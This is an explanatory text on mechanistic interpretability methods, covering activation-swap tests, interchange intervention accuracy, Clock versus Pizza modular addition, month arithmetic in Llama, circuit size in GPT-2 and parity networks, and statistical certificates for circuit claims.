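Each prompt for Gemma listed ten people, each filling a container with a liquid, and ended with a question such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. If so, replacing the last token's layer 15 vector in the base prompt with the one from the source prompt should make the model name the person in the base's list who is at the same position as the source's answer. This usually worked for positions near the ends of the list and failed for positions 4 to 9.

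On new prompts, a classifier that used only the position picked out a bucket with an IIA of 90%. A classifier that used features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations down into many features with only a few of them active at a time, reached 98%. Most swaps in this bucket should change the answer, so the high IIA is strong evidence that the hypothesis holds for those positions.

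The Llama result is much weaker. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the language as English, so a site with no effect would pass every swap between cities that share a language and fail every swap between cities that don't. This would produce language buckets like those the researchers found. The buckets therefore don't show that the site affects the model's answers, although the researchers concluded that it separates a few major languages without representing language in general. A classifier could predict the buckets with 90% accuracy, but this shows only that the activations contain information about the language.

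### Several mechanisms on the same input

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that Gemma uses three mechanisms at once, rather than simply switching to another algorithm in the middle of the list, where the failure occurs. The *positional* mechanism uses the place in the list, the *lexical* mechanism uses the name in the question, and the *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself.

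Suppose the base pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. Without a swap, the answer is "tea". The source pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. After a swap, the positional mechanism gives "jam", the second item in the base. The lexical mechanism gives "ale", because the base pairs Ann with ale. The reflexive mechanism gives "pie", the source's answer, which is also in the base.

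In lists of 20 groups with three items each, the positional mechanism accounted for about 20% of Gemma's answers about the middle groups. The researchers fitted a model that adds up the contributions of the three mechanisms. The weights, and how far the positional contribution spreads to neighboring positions, depend on place in the list. On held-out combinations of positions, the model's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's output probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A version with only the positional mechanism and no spread scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every item equal probability.

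This is good evidence that all three mechanisms matter. But each output distribution in the comparison is an average over 150 swaps, so the fit can't show whether Gemma combines the mechanisms on every prompt or uses different ones for different prompts. The opening example has the same ambiguity.

### When a division of the inputs answers the question

Dividing the inputs can always raise a score. A group of one input scores perfectly, because swapping an input with itself changes nothing, so a hypothesis with enough groups would cover every task without explaining anything. To guard against this, Geiger and colleagues required at least one swap in a set to change the answer. In an earlier study, they also checked what the examples in the largest set had in common. Those 98 examples used only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific nouns, so the set was not a random sample. Li and colleagues'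 classifiers provide a stronger check, because the division has to predict results on inputs that weren't used to make it.

Comparing the groups with random ones is another useful control. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, grouped inputs by which connections in the model mattered most for each one. They then looked for a separate circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections, for each group. In seven cases they had strong evidence that two variants of a task rely on different mechanisms. Their groups showed a clear boundary between the variants in four of these cases and a weaker one in a fifth, while random groups showed a boundary in two. In the other cases, their groups were not consistently more structured than random ones.

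Even stable differences between groups of inputs need not mean different algorithms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models for copying sequences of common or rare tokens. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found for one group of tokens also helped with the others, and activation swaps between groups succeeded. The researchers concluded that they had no reliable evidence of different computations. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks on a task with two rules. The tests found the difference in the six networks that used separate components for each rule.

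Successful swaps between groups are evidence for a shared algorithm. Failed swaps are harder to interpret. In the toy logic task, swaps between buckets failed even though one formula covered all the inputs. Before concluding that a network runs two algorithms, an experimenter should look for a single, more detailed algorithm that also accounts for the results of swaps between groups.

If no single algorithm fits every input, a set of algorithms that each fit some inputs can still be a proper answer. Many ordinary programs contain a branch, such as one that looks up products of small numbers in a table and uses long multiplication for large ones. A description of such a program must include both methods and the rule that chooses between them. A classifier that predicts from activations which group an input belongs to doesn't show that the network uses this rule, because a probe can find information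 the network doesn't use. A better test would be to find a site that carries the choice of method and replace only its activation with the one from a source input. If the network uses the rule, it should then apply the source's method to the base's numbers. If both methods are correct, the answer won't reveal the change, so the experimenter would also need to swap a variable that only one of the methods computes.

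## Modular and calendar arithmetic

It is hard to find a swap that distinguishes between algorithms that start from the same representations, give the same answers, and differ only in the step that combines their inputs. The best-known case is *modular addition*, the arithmetic of a clock face, which adds a and b and subtracts a fixed number p if the sum is at least p. With p = 12, 8 + 6 = 2.

### Clock and Pizza

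A network trained on this task usually learns a vector for each number, and the vectors lie on a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. With p = 12 and k = 1, the numbers are 30° apart, as on a clock face. Most networks use several circles with different frequencies.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and described two algorithms that start from these circles.

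- Clock adds the two angles. This takes multiplication, because cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb, and the sine has a similar formula. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found this algorithm in a small transformer, whose attention layer can multiply.
- Pizza adds the two vectors, as one adds arrows in geometry. The sum is 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) times a vector of length 1 at the angle w(a+b)/2. Its direction gives half the angle of the answer, so Pizza then has to double the angle.

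For 8 + 6, the angles are 240° and 180°. Clock adds them to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. In Pizza, the sum vector has length 1.73 and points to 210°, which doubles to 420°. For 1 + 1, the sum vector has length 2 and points to 30°, which doubles to 60°. These two sum vectors point in opposite directions, but doubling their angles gives the same answer. ReLU units can approximate the doubling with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| stays within about 0.17 of cos 2t.

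Both algorithms then score every candidate answer c, and the network outputs the one with the highest score:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

Both scores are highest at c = a + b. Pizza's extra factor weakens its score as the two numbers get closer to opposite sides of the circle. For example, the vectors for 1 and 7 on a clock face cancel, leaving no angle to double. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p is odd, but some are nearly so, and a network can compensate by using several circles on which different pairs are nearly opposite.

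### The tests that told them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention they had fixed to a constant, so that the attention could only add the vectors.

| Test | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

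Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to a's vector affects a score in the same way as the same change to b's vector. In Pizza the effects are the same, because the score depends only on the sum of the two vectors. In Clock, the effect of changing a's vector depends on b, and the formula gives a similarity of cos(w(a−b)) for each pair, which averages zero over all pairs. The standard network's 33% therefore rules out a pure Pizza, but it doesn't fit an exact Clock either.

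Distance irrelevance measures how much the score of the correct answer varies among pairs with the same a−b, relative to its variation over all pairs. A low value means that a−b largely determines the score, as in the Pizza algorithm.

The researchers also kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and compared its scores with the two formulas. Pizza's formula explained about 99% of the variance and Clock's about 75%. Clock's figure is that high only because the formulas are so similar. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that Clock's terms explained 81% of the variance in scores generated from an exact Pizza formula, and that Pizza's terms explained 81% of the variance in scores from an exact Clock formula.

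When Zhong and colleagues blended constant and standard attention, the networks' algorithm changed from Pizza to Clock as the share of standard attention rose. This applies only to the networks with circular vectors, about a third of the one-layer networks they trained.

### What a swap would add

These tests use gradients, scores and edited input vectors, but no activation swaps. The expected result of a swap is derived here from the two formulas, not from an experiment.

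The intervention site is the vector that enters the ReLU layer. In the Clock algorithm, this vector is the point on the circle at the angle of a + b, while in the Pizza algorithm it is half the sum of the two input vectors. With p = 12, the base (1, 1) and source (8, 6) have the same sum mod 12 but different values of a − b.

| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Site on the base | (0.50, 0.87) | (0.87, 0.50) |
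| Site on the source | (0.50, 0.87) | (−0.75, −0.43) |
| Answer after swapping the whole site | 2 | 2 |
| Score of the answer 2, before and after | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.87 |
| Answer after swapping the first coordinate only | 2 | 10 |

If we swap the whole site, the two algorithms give the same label and differ only in the strength of the output. The same holds for any two inputs with equal sums and any number of circles, because every circle's score still peaks at the shared sum, except for a pair whose Pizza vectors all have length zero. IIA checks only the label, so both algorithms would score 100%. The difference in strength matters only if the network is noisy enough for a weak signal to produce a wrong answer. An experimenter can see this difference without a swap by running both inputs and comparing the scores.

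Using inputs with different sums doesn't help, because swapping the whole site then gives the source's answer under both algorithms.

Swapping only part of the site distinguishes Pizza from Clock. Under Pizza, taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base gives the vector (−0.75, 0.50), which points to 146°. Doubling that angle gives 293°, and the nearest number is 10. Under Clock, two inputs with the same sum have identical activations at the site, so swapping any part of it between them cannot change the answer. In a network that kept a and b in separate parts, swapping only the part for a would give 8 + 1 = 9.

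### One algorithm or two?

Two 2025 papers by overlapping groups of researchers argued that the contrast between Clock and Pizza was overstated. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposed one algorithm that covers both. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number below 91 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, 10 is the only such number with remainders 3 and 10. A prime modulus p, such as 59, has no such factors, but each frequency in a network still narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that are neighbors on its circle, and the groups overlap most strongly at the correct answer. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p.

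McCracken and colleagues don't contradict Zhong and colleagues. They compare their proposed algorithm to breadth-first search, which programmers can implement in several ways, and accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features it uses. Their algorithm is coarser than Clock and Pizza and is correct whichever of the two the network runs, so evidence for it doesn't show which one the network runs.

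In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) claimed that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and looked at their inputs over all pairs (a, b). In networks with standard attention, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published, the points filled a disc, as Pizza implies, instead of lying on a circle, as Clock implies. The researchers also proved that the disc must appear if each neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b and the two waves are aligned. If the waves are not aligned, the layer keeps a and b separate, which does not produce the Clock's circle either.

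The proof relies on a regularity seen in neurons in practice, which training doesn't guarantee. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) describes a case in which a neuron trained on its own doesn't settle on a single frequency. But McCracken and colleagues found that simple waves fit first-layer neurons well in many networks.

Other results suggest that networks with constant and standard attention differ in degree rather than sharing a single algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared where neurons respond most strongly across hundreds of networks. On their measure, where zero means identical distributions, constant and standard attention differed by only about 0.03, compared with 0.29 between a network that adds the vectors and one that receives them side by side. But on gradient symmetricity, constant and standard attention differed by 0.78,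 which they label a very strong difference in their table, although they conclude in the text that the two are very close under all metrics. They also found a few neurons in the standard networks that respond to a + b directly, as if attention did a little of the multiplying. When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle in their standard network, its accuracy did not depend on a−b, which is hard to explain if that circle ran a pure Pizza algorithm.

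A partial swap between inputs with equal sums would be a useful test. If the disc account is right, such swaps should often change the answers of standard networks too. High distance irrelevance can't replace this test. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* had a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, which suggests Clock, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also measured high values in networks that keep a and b separate.

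### Which month comes six months after August?

Language models face a similar task when someone asks about months, weekdays or hours. Llama-3.1-8B, a small 2024 language model from Meta, represents the months on a circle, so it could plausibly work like the small networks. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, compared two algorithms:

- Rotation starts at August on a circle of twelve, moves six steps around it, and arrives at February.
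- Add-then-reduce converts August to 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14 as in ordinary arithmetic, and then converts 14 to February.

The two algorithms give the same answers if a model runs them without error, so Llama's errors are a first clue to which one it uses. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of those that went past December. Many of the harder questions had offsets above twelve, such as "twenty months after October", but the published figures imply that accuracy past December was still only about 67% for offsets of up to twelve. Rotation doesn't explain this drop, since moving from December to January is a step like any other.

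The researchers then used DAS at the last token of the prompt to look for three variables: the starting month, the offset and the resulting month. They used 3,584 pairs of prompts for training and 512 for testing. With the base "two months after April" and the source "six months after October", swapping the starting month should give December, swapping the offset should give October, and swapping the resulting month should give April, the source's own answer. The table shows the IIA at layer 18, before and after the layer's *MLP*, the block of neurons that follows attention.

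| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The IIA for the starting month falls by about 80 points after the MLP. This is good evidence that Llama combines the month and the offset in layer 18. It is not evidence about how Llama combines them, because rotation and add-then-reduce both have a starting month, an offset and a resulting month, and predict the same output for every swap in the table.

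Add-then-reduce and rotation differ in one variable, the sum before reduction. Under add-then-reduce, "two months after January" has the sum 3 and "fourteen months after January" has the sum 15. Under rotation, both are March. A swap between two month questions can't reveal this difference, because Llama would turn either sum into March. A swap can distinguish two algorithms only if they differ in the swapped variable and the rest of the computation lets that difference affect the output.

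Feucht and colleagues therefore changed the base to a plain addition prompt, which doesn't reduce its sum.

| Source | Base | Rotation | Add-then-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months after August | Two months after April | February | February |
| Six months after August | 5 + 3 = | Not 14 | 14 |
| 6 + 8 = | Two months after April | No clear prediction | February |

One experiment swapped the combined subspace that DAS had found for the results of the two tasks. Swaps from month questions into addition prompts produced the sum before reduction modulo 12 in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, and never produced a month. Month questions with the same answer but different sums gave different numbers. Even when Llama had answered the month question incorrectly, the swap produced the correct sum 63% of the time, which suggests that many of its mistakes come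 from reducing the sum and not from the addition.

Swaps in the other direction also worked. After a swap from "6 + 8 =", Llama tended to answer month questions with February, about as reliably as it answers ordinary month questions. For weekdays and hours, the success rate was at least 40%. In the hours task, swaps from the middle layers carried over the unreduced sum and swaps from later layers carried over the reduced hour, which is direct evidence that Llama adds before it reduces.

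### Circles of ten

The researchers trained probes on plain addition and found that layer 18 of Llama represents the sum on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, but not 12. On the circle with period 10, for example, 4, 14 and 24 share one position. Moving the activations along these circles to represent a different sum shifted the answers for months, weekdays and hours toward that sum, although the probes weren't trained on those tasks. The researchers had to amplify the signal to ten times its usual size, which suggests that other parts of the activations also matter.

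They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP. Zeroing these neurons reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. In the cyclic tasks, about 17 of the 28 read the starting value through one set of weights and the offset through another, then multiply the two. Clock also needs a product of this kind, so this mechanism differs from Clock mostly in the size of the circles.

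These periods also explain the answers that were too large by 100. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, and swapping the circles can't determine whether Llama outputs 14 or 114. The variable at this site is therefore better described as the sum modulo 100 than as the full sum.

### Remaining doubts

The evidence is weakest for weekdays. Swaps between weekday questions and addition prompts fit the predictions only if Monday counts as 5, while the steering experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. Choosing the numbering after seeing the results makes a match easier to get, so these scores are weaker evidence than those for months and hours.

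The swaps between tasks also put Llama in a state it would not reach on its own, with the result of a month question inside an addition prompt. Such a swap could succeed through activation directions that Llama doesn't normally use, a problem that also arises with two-digit addition. The agreement between swaps made each way and the effect of removing the neurons make this less likely here. But the swaps succeeded 40% to 60% of the time, so another mechanism may contribute to some answers.

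The study covers one model and only questions that count forward. It also doesn't show how Llama gets from 14 to February. The circle of twelve months appears at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition, and the researchers did not test whether Llama uses it for this step. Their probes searched for the circle only in the five directions in which the activations vary most, so they could have missed one in an earlier layer.

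## Parity networks and GPT-2 models that behave alike but use different components

Clock and Pizza differ in a formula, but networks can also differ in how many of their parts hold a variable, even when they give the same answers and perhaps follow the same steps. In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted those parts in 30 small networks and 13 language models, and worked out how many swaps an experimenter needs to be sure of the count.

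### Two networks that give the same output

The first example is a pair of networks, each with four on-off units that update simultaneously. The input is the starting state of unit 1, and the output is the state of one unit after two updates.

- In the recurrent network, each unit reads the other three and turns on if an odd number of them are on. The output is unit 1.
- In the chain, unit 2 copies unit 1, unit 3 copies unit 2, and unit 4 copies unit 3. The output is unit 3.

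If no unit makes an error, both networks return the input. This is obvious for the chain. In the recurrent network, units 1 to 4 start in states x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. After one update, modulo 2, unit 2 holds x₁ + x₃ + x₄, unit 3 holds x₁ + x₂ + x₄, and unit 4 holds x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Unit 1 then adds these three values. The total is 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + 2x₄, which is odd exactly when x₁ is 1.

The units make random errors. In the recurrent network they are right 78% to 85% of the time, and He and colleagues chose the chain's reliability so that each network's output equals the input 57.8% of the time from every starting state. An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output after two updates therefore cannot tell which network it is, however many trials they run. Recording a single unit after the first update identifies the network at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording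 all four units does so in about four.

The two networks' outputs match only at this delay. They differ after one update or three, so a broader behavioral test would distinguish this pair. But He and colleagues proved that, for any one delay chosen in advance, every network of this kind has a feedforward network that matches it at that delay.

Swapping unit values would also distinguish the two networks. Suppose all units are off at the start of the base run, and only unit 1 is on at the start of the source run. The table shows the output if we swap units after the first update. We derived these outputs from the wiring, ignoring random errors.

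| Units swapped | Recurrent network | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Units 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Units 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping unit 2 alone, or all three units, would not distinguish the networks. The recurrent network encodes the input in the parity of three units, so swapping one flips the output and swapping two flips it back. A larger site can therefore do worse than a smaller one inside it.

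### Thirty networks trained on parity

He and colleagues then trained 30 gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a small state, here six numbers. After each bit, the network had to output whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 30 learned to do this correctly for all 64 six-bit sequences.

For each swap, the network read three bits of a base sequence and, separately, three bits of a source sequence. Some of its six units then took their values from the source run, and the network read three more bits. Suppose the base is 110, the source is 100 and the last three bits are 010. Without a swap, the network should output "odd", because the base and the last three bits contain three ones. If the swapped units carry the parity, the network should add one more 1 to the source's odd count and output "even".

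The researchers computed IIA exactly for every set of units, over all 512 combinations of bits. A set with no effect on the output scores about 50%, because the base and source have the same parity half the time. The smallest set that scored above 90% had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

These sizes depend on the 90% threshold. Early in the training of one network, the best set of three units rose past it, so the size dropped from four to three, although accuracy was 100% before and after. The sizes also depend on the choice to swap individual units. In the hierarchical equality network, a rotation isolated a variable that no tested set of neurons carried. A rotation might also find the parity in one or two dimensions in all 30 of these networks.

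### Who gets the drink?

The language models performed *indirect-object identification*. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. The source prompt has the same names in the same order but repeats "Mary" instead of "John" ("Mary gave a drink to"), so its answer is "John".

The researchers swapped the outputs of *attention heads*, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, in 12 layers of 12. In each swap, the researchers replaced the outputs of some heads at the last token with those from the source prompt. The swap succeeded if the model then favored the source prompt's answer. They ran these swaps on OpenAI's original model and on five versions that a Stanford project had trained from scratch, using the same recipe but different random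 seeds.

The table gives the highest IIA among sets of each size, measured over 2,048 pairs of prompts. The last column gives the typical number of swaps needed to show that a set of that size scores above 90%, with at most a 5% chance of error.

| Model | Accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 90% | Swaps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 heads | 93,916 |
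| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 heads | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 heads | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 heads | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 heads | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 heads | 656 |

The source input's answer always differs from the base input's, so heads with no effect would score close to zero. The high scores are therefore good evidence that these heads carry whatever determines the answer. The researchers swapped whole outputs without a learned map. This strengthens the evidence because untrained language models can pass swap tests on this task if the map is flexible enough.

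The difference between three heads and two doesn't come from the random seed alone, because the Stanford models also scale their attention differently from OpenAI's. At a 90% threshold, all five Stanford models need two heads. At 95%, seeds 49 and 343 need three and the others need two, so models that differ only in their seed can need different numbers of heads. In one of these models, the number needed at 95% went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy barely changed.

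He and colleagues found similar differences in newer models. Three Qwen2.5 models recall the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads, while those with 0.5 billion and 3 billion need exactly three.

### Does a different number of heads mean a different algorithm?

Every hypothesis tested in this study is an algorithm with one intermediate variable, either the parity so far or whatever distinguishes the two prompts. The site is the set of units or heads hypothesized to store that variable. All 30 parity networks and all six GPT-2 models passed for some site, so the results fit one algorithm per task, which different networks implement with different numbers of units or heads. He and colleagues conclude that equally accurate networks implement different circuits. The data support this, but they aren't evidence that the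 networks run different algorithms.

Two heads may do the same job. Suppose a model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 3 points, and swapping one head shifts this preference 2.5 points toward "John" while swapping another shifts it 2 points. Neither swap alone changes the answer, but making both does. In a model where a single head shifted the preference by 4.5 points, swapping that head would be enough. The two models would differ in size but run the same algorithm.

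The locations of the heads suggest a shared design among the Stanford models. In each one, the smallest set has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, counting from zero, and no other pair of the 10,296 possible passes. GPT-2 small's three heads are in layers 7 and 8. Heads within a layer have no meaningful order, so it doesn't matter that one model uses head 4 of layer 8 and another uses head 0.

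However, models with the same number of heads could run different algorithms that these swaps can't separate. For example, the heads could carry either the name the model should output or that name's position in the list. If Mary and John appear in the same order in both prompts, both algorithms predict "John" after the swap. Separating them requires a source with different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". After the swap, the model should prefer "Bob" if the heads carry the name, and "John", the second name in the base, if they carry the position.

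The parity swaps likewise can't distinguish a network that stores the parity from one that counts the ones and checks at the end whether the count is odd.

### Two copies of the same variable

*Redundancy* is another reason for networks with the same algorithm to use different numbers of parts. An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) has the simplest case. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is

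Y = A or B

so Y always equals X. Researchers often judge a circuit by its *faithfulness*: they switch off everything outside it and check whether the network's outputs stay the same. If we set B to 0, the output is A, which equals X, so the circuit {A} is perfectly faithful. So are {B} and {A, B}. Preferring smaller circuits removes {A, B} but can't decide between {A} and {B}, because the two nodes are interchangeable.

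Swapping single nodes distinguishes the three circuits. Each circuit's prediction in the table comes from running the network with all nodes outside the circuit set to 0.

| Base X | Source X | Node swapped | Network's output | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

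Only {A, B} is right in every row, so the swaps identify the circuit that faithfulness scores can't.

When the base is 0, swapping A alone changes the output, so A looks important. When the base is 1, swapping either node alone changes nothing, and someone who tested only in this direction might conclude that the network uses neither. In larger networks, switching off an important component sometimes has little effect because other components compensate, which researchers call the *hydra effect*.

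By He and colleagues' measure, A alone has an IIA of 75% because it fails on one of the four ordered pairs of inputs, base 1 with source 0. The smallest set above 90% is therefore {A, B}. In a network with a single copy, Y = A, it would be {A}. Both networks store the input and output the stored value, so they run the same algorithm if we treat the two copies as one variable. A finer algorithm with separate variables for A and B describes only the network with two copies.

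This example is easy because we know in advance which nodes to swap. Finding the right swaps in a large network, where a second pathway may matter only for some inputs, is still an open problem, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges.

One way to find out how often explanations tie is to list all of them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks trained on Boolean functions, which were small enough for them to enumerate the candidates completely. They found four kinds of ambiguity:

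- Several circuits reproduce the same behavior.
- One circuit has several interpretations.
- Several algorithms align with the same network.
- One algorithm aligns with several subspaces of the network.

Different explanations of which algorithm a network runs can be compatible. Two subspaces may hold copies of one variable, and several algorithms may be nested or recoded versions of one another, as in the equality task. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that many of the explanations Méloux and colleagues found are incompatible, and that many incompatible circuits remain even after selecting for faithfulness and small size.

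The smallest sufficient set of heads was unique in every GPT-2 model, so these results look less ambiguous. But He and colleagues searched only sets of whole heads at one token, which left far fewer ways for two sets to tie for smallest.

### What a claim about a circuit costs

The large differences in the last column of the GPT-2 table come from how close each score is to the threshold. He and colleagues explain this with a general theory. They define a *certificate* as a rule that lets an experimenter stop at any time and assert a claim, with a probability of at most α of asserting it if it is false. The *information distance* D* is the average evidence per trial that separates the actual network from the nearest possible network for which the claim is false, if the experimenter divides the trials among the available experiments in the best way. A certificate that is sure to confirm a true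 claim eventually needs, on average, at least

log(1/α) ÷ D*

trials. If D* is zero, as it is for the recurrent network and the chain when only the input and output are visible, no number of trials is enough.

For the claim that some set of at most k heads has an IIA above τ, D* depends only on the best such set. If its IIA is μ, then

D* = μ log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

With τ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the best pair in the seed 81 model (97.5%) has D* ≈ 0.043, so the bound is 3.0 ÷ 0.043, or about 70 swaps. GPT-2 small's best three heads (90.5%) have D* ≈ 0.00014, so the bound is about 21,000 swaps. The certificates in the table needed roughly four to six times these minimums. When μ is close to τ, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of swaps needed.

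One example is enough to show that some set of heads suffices, but showing that no smaller set does means ruling out every smaller set, and the swaps needed add up across all of them. Most small sets take few swaps to rule out because they nearly always fail. If a pair's true IIA were 90% or more, two failures in a row would have a probability of at most 1%, so two failed swaps are enough to reject it. But the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters has 336 heads, which form 56,280 pairs. Ruling them all out for indirect-object identification took 112,560 swaps, exactly two per pair, whereas 532 swaps were enough to show that some set of at most five heads passes.

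Testing so many pairs doesn't increase the risk of wrongly concluding that no pair suffices, because that mistake requires rejecting a pair that does suffice. Concluding that some pair suffices does need a correction for the number of tests, because one of thousands of candidates may pass by luck.

Researchers usually run a batch of prompts, calculate the IIA of each candidate set, and report the smallest set above the threshold. He and colleagues measured how often this produces a false claim in the GPT-2 models. They set the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's true score, which makes the claim that the set passes false. Because of sampling error, the usual method still made that claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. For a score near 90%, the standard error is 3 points with 100 prompts and about 0.7 points with 2,000, both larger than the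 half-point gap. The certificate made none of these false claims in 3,600 tests.

A set of heads that reaches 89.5% instead of 90% performs almost as well, so we can learn little from these errors about what the heads do. The errors matter when comparing circuit sizes, because a difference of one head between two models may come from the sample of prompts. The sample may also determine how algorithms rank when their IIAs differ by a point or two.

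### Checking results early, and choosing the next swap

The usual error bars also assume that the experimenter fixed the number of swaps in advance. In practice, people often check the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this problem with *confidence sequences*, error bars that hold at every sample size at once. These are wider than the usual error bars. With about 4,600 swaps fixed in advance, a standard bound gives an IIA to within 2 points at 95% confidence, while the paper's simplest confidence sequence gives it to within 4.8 points. A version that adapts to the variance of the scores reduced the number of swaps needed to establish a claim by a factor of 10 to 30 in the paper's experiments, which included indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small.

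Asiaee's method also lets experimenters search for failures. They can sample more of the swaps that seem likely to fail, then weight each result to correct for the uneven sampling. The claim still concerns the original mix of swaps. They have to state that mix because an explanation can pass a test that swaps each variable with a probability of 10% and fail a much stricter one that swaps each with a probability of 50%.

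Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, automated the choice of interventions that separate rival algorithms. Their procedure starts with a list of candidate models that all fit the observed data. It repeatedly picks an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree, runs it on the real system, and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong result. It stops when no allowed intervention separates the remaining candidates. If the true model was on the list, all the remaining candidates agree with it on every allowed intervention.

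They tested this on networks that read images of three handwritten digits, in which ink color tracked digit size. Ordinary networks made no errors on new images of this kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels 26% of the time, and color-based labels disagreed with the shape-based labels at the same rate. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish what a network was responding to.

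The guarantee fails if the true model isn't among the candidates. When a network bypassed an internal unit that all the candidates relied on, the procedure could finish normally and certify a wrong result. Twenty extra randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of these invalid certificates.

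## Untrained networks that pass the test

Running more swaps makes an IIA score more precise, but the swaps can still succeed for reasons unrelated to the network's algorithm. Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm for indirect-object identification to language models whose weights were still random, with an IIA of 100%. They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every network matches every algorithm that solves its task if the experimenter may use any alignment map.

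### Three kinds of alignment map

An alignment map is an invertible function φ that the experimenter applies to a layer's activations before a swap and undoes afterwards with its inverse φ⁻¹, as DAS does with a rotation. Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map:

- *Neuron-aligned* maps leave the activations as they are, so a swap replaces whole neurons. A search builds the site by adding whichever neurons improve the match most.
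- *Linear* maps rotate the layer, as in DAS, so a swap can replace any set of directions in it.
- *Non-linear* maps can also bend the layer, so a swap can replace quantities that don't lie along any direction.

For the non-linear maps, the researchers used a *reversible network*. Each of its layers splits the activations into two halves, p and q, and computes

p′ = p + F(q)
q′ = q + G(p′)

where F and G are small neural networks. Subtracting in the opposite order recovers the original halves: q = q′ − G(p′), and then p = p′ − F(q). The map is therefore invertible however complicated F and G are, and extra layers make it more flexible.

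The definition of causal abstraction allows all three kinds. Researchers who choose rotations usually assume the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a network stores each variable along particular directions of a layer.

### A perfect score for the wrong algorithm

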